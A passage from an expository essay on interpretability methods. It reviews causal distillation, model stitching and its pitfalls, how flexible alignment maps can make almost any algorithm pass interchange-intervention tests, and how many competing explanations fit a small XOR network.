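*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) used the test as a training signal. The teacher was BERT, which has 12 layers and fills in missing words, and the students had six or three layers. Each training step used a pair of sentences, such as "The water ___ solid" as the source and "I ate some ___" as the base. The researchers picked a student layer and the teacher layer or layers assigned to it. In both models, they replaced the base sentence's states at 30 per cent of the word positions with states from the source sentence, then penalised the student if its output differed from the teacher's. They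 added this penalty to the usual ones for outputs, hidden states and the task itself.

| Six-layer student, average of 15 runs | Standard distillation | Best version with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.69 | 13.45 |
| Language understanding (GLUE) | 75.80 | 77.14 |
| Finding names in text (F1) | 92.12 | 92.47 |
| Answering questions, exact matches | 70.23% | 71.96% |

The performance gains were modest but consistent, and larger in smaller students. But a student can do a task better without working more like its teacher. The direct test would measure how often the two models agree after swaps not used in training.

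Some of the benefit of swapping may come from the extra training examples it creates, whichever layers are paired. In one version, Wu and colleagues paired two early layers of the six-layer student with two of the teacher's last layers, which is an odd correspondence for models that build up their answers layer by layer. This student scored 76.80 on language understanding, against 76.67 for the corresponding version that paired all the layers in order. Pairing all the layers in order did give better perplexity, however (13.59 against 14.93).

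Because each swap replaces the whole state above a word, the signal also doesn't constrain individual units. Reordering the units within a layer, together with their connections, would leave the student's penalty unchanged.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching applies a similar test to two trained networks. A researcher freezes the first layers of network A and the last layers of network B, then trains a small layer between them, usually linear, to map A's activations to inputs for B. If the combination performs at least as well as B alone, many researchers conclude that A and B represent similar information where they are joined.

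Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. They used image networks because the information in them is easier to control than in a language model. They gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, and trained one network to use only the shape and another to use only the colour. They could successfully join the colour network's first layers to the shape network's last layers at every point they tried.

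To rule out the possibility that information about shape had leaked through the colour network, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain patches of colour, with no digits, into one trained on grey digits. The combined network sorted the patches with 100 per cent accuracy, while the digit network alone reached 99 per cent on its own digits. Stitching also worked when they replaced the colour network with clusters of random numbers, one cluster for each class.

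Harder tasks gave similar results, but only in later layers. Joining a network trained on photographs to one trained on birdsong produced a combination that classified photographs with 15 per cent accuracy if the join came early and 88 per cent if it came just before the final layer. The birdsong network scored 78 per cent on its own task.

Their explanation is that the translating layer only has to move each of the sender's clusters to a place where the receiver will give the desired label. The layer can learn to make a digit network label every 7 as an 8. Accuracy fell when they blurred the clusters of random numbers, as this explanation predicts. A failed stitch is also inconclusive, because training may have missed a good translation.

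In a reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) criticises the standard method for ignoring invariances, the changes to an input that a network disregards. These are changes of background for the shape network and changes of digit for the colour network. Showing the stitched network a 3 on the background that used to go with 7 would expose the difference. The paper also proposes training the translating layer to reproduce the receiver's internal activity in every layer after the join except the last, so that a correct label is no longer enough. Both changes make the test stricter, but clusters of noise could still imitate the receiver's usual activity if the researcher tried only familiar inputs.

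### When the map does the work

Interchange interventions have a related weakness. Researchers often use them to compare a network with an algorithm, but they rarely know which units hold each step of the algorithm. They therefore train an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates, convert the result back, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after the corresponding swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that match.

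*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, essentially any algorithm for the task can pass this test. The proof's main assumptions are that the network performs the task, that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that some state in each layer produces each possible output. Because each state then identifies the input it came from, φ can be constructed to recover the inputs used in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and give the network a state that produces this answer. A network that computes b + c first would then pass as one that computes a + b first, as long as its states still identified all three numbers.

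Constructing such a map requires perfect knowledge of the network, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether training could find a similar one. The task was to work out who receives something, and the algorithm had one internal step, which decides whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy was close to 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

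One reply is to restrict the map, usually to rotations and reflections. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy with such a map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as it should in a useful test. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. The test would miss a step that a network stores non-linearly, much as the multiplication networks looked disorderly until someone chose the right waves. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

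Testing on new inputs is the more persuasive reply. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the flexible map failed on the random model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where the linear map did reasonably well. The flexible map had apparently learned facts about particular names in the random model and something more general in the trained one. This doesn't guarantee that the map found the right algorithm, since two different algorithms could both generalise to new names.

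Causal distillation avoids the problem in one respect. Wu and colleagues fixed in advance which layers of the two models correspond and then trained the student, so no flexible map could perform the computation instead of the student.

### Many explanations of one network

Restricting the map may still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Two ways to compute it are "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough that they could list the possible explanations and check them all.

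Researchers found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be interpreted as logical steps in an average of 536 consistent ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement each one. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, in a total of 159 placements. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

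Some of these explanations are compatible. A network with spare units can contain several circuits that are each sufficient, just as GPT-2 has backup heads, and a complete description would include them all. Explanations conflict more seriously when they assign different algorithms to the same units. The task also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. Training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, but not to one. This reduction is consistent with the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

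Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to decide between explanations, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify every part it leaves out. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets researchers predict and control the network well enough for the purpose at hand.

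Haskins and Adams's circuits partly meet the stricter demand. Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered GPT2's score by 19 per cent and DistilGPT2's by 20 per cent, while ablating the circuit left both models unable to do the task. The two models could still differ in the components outside the circuits, which account for about a fifth of each score, without affecting the comparison of their heads.
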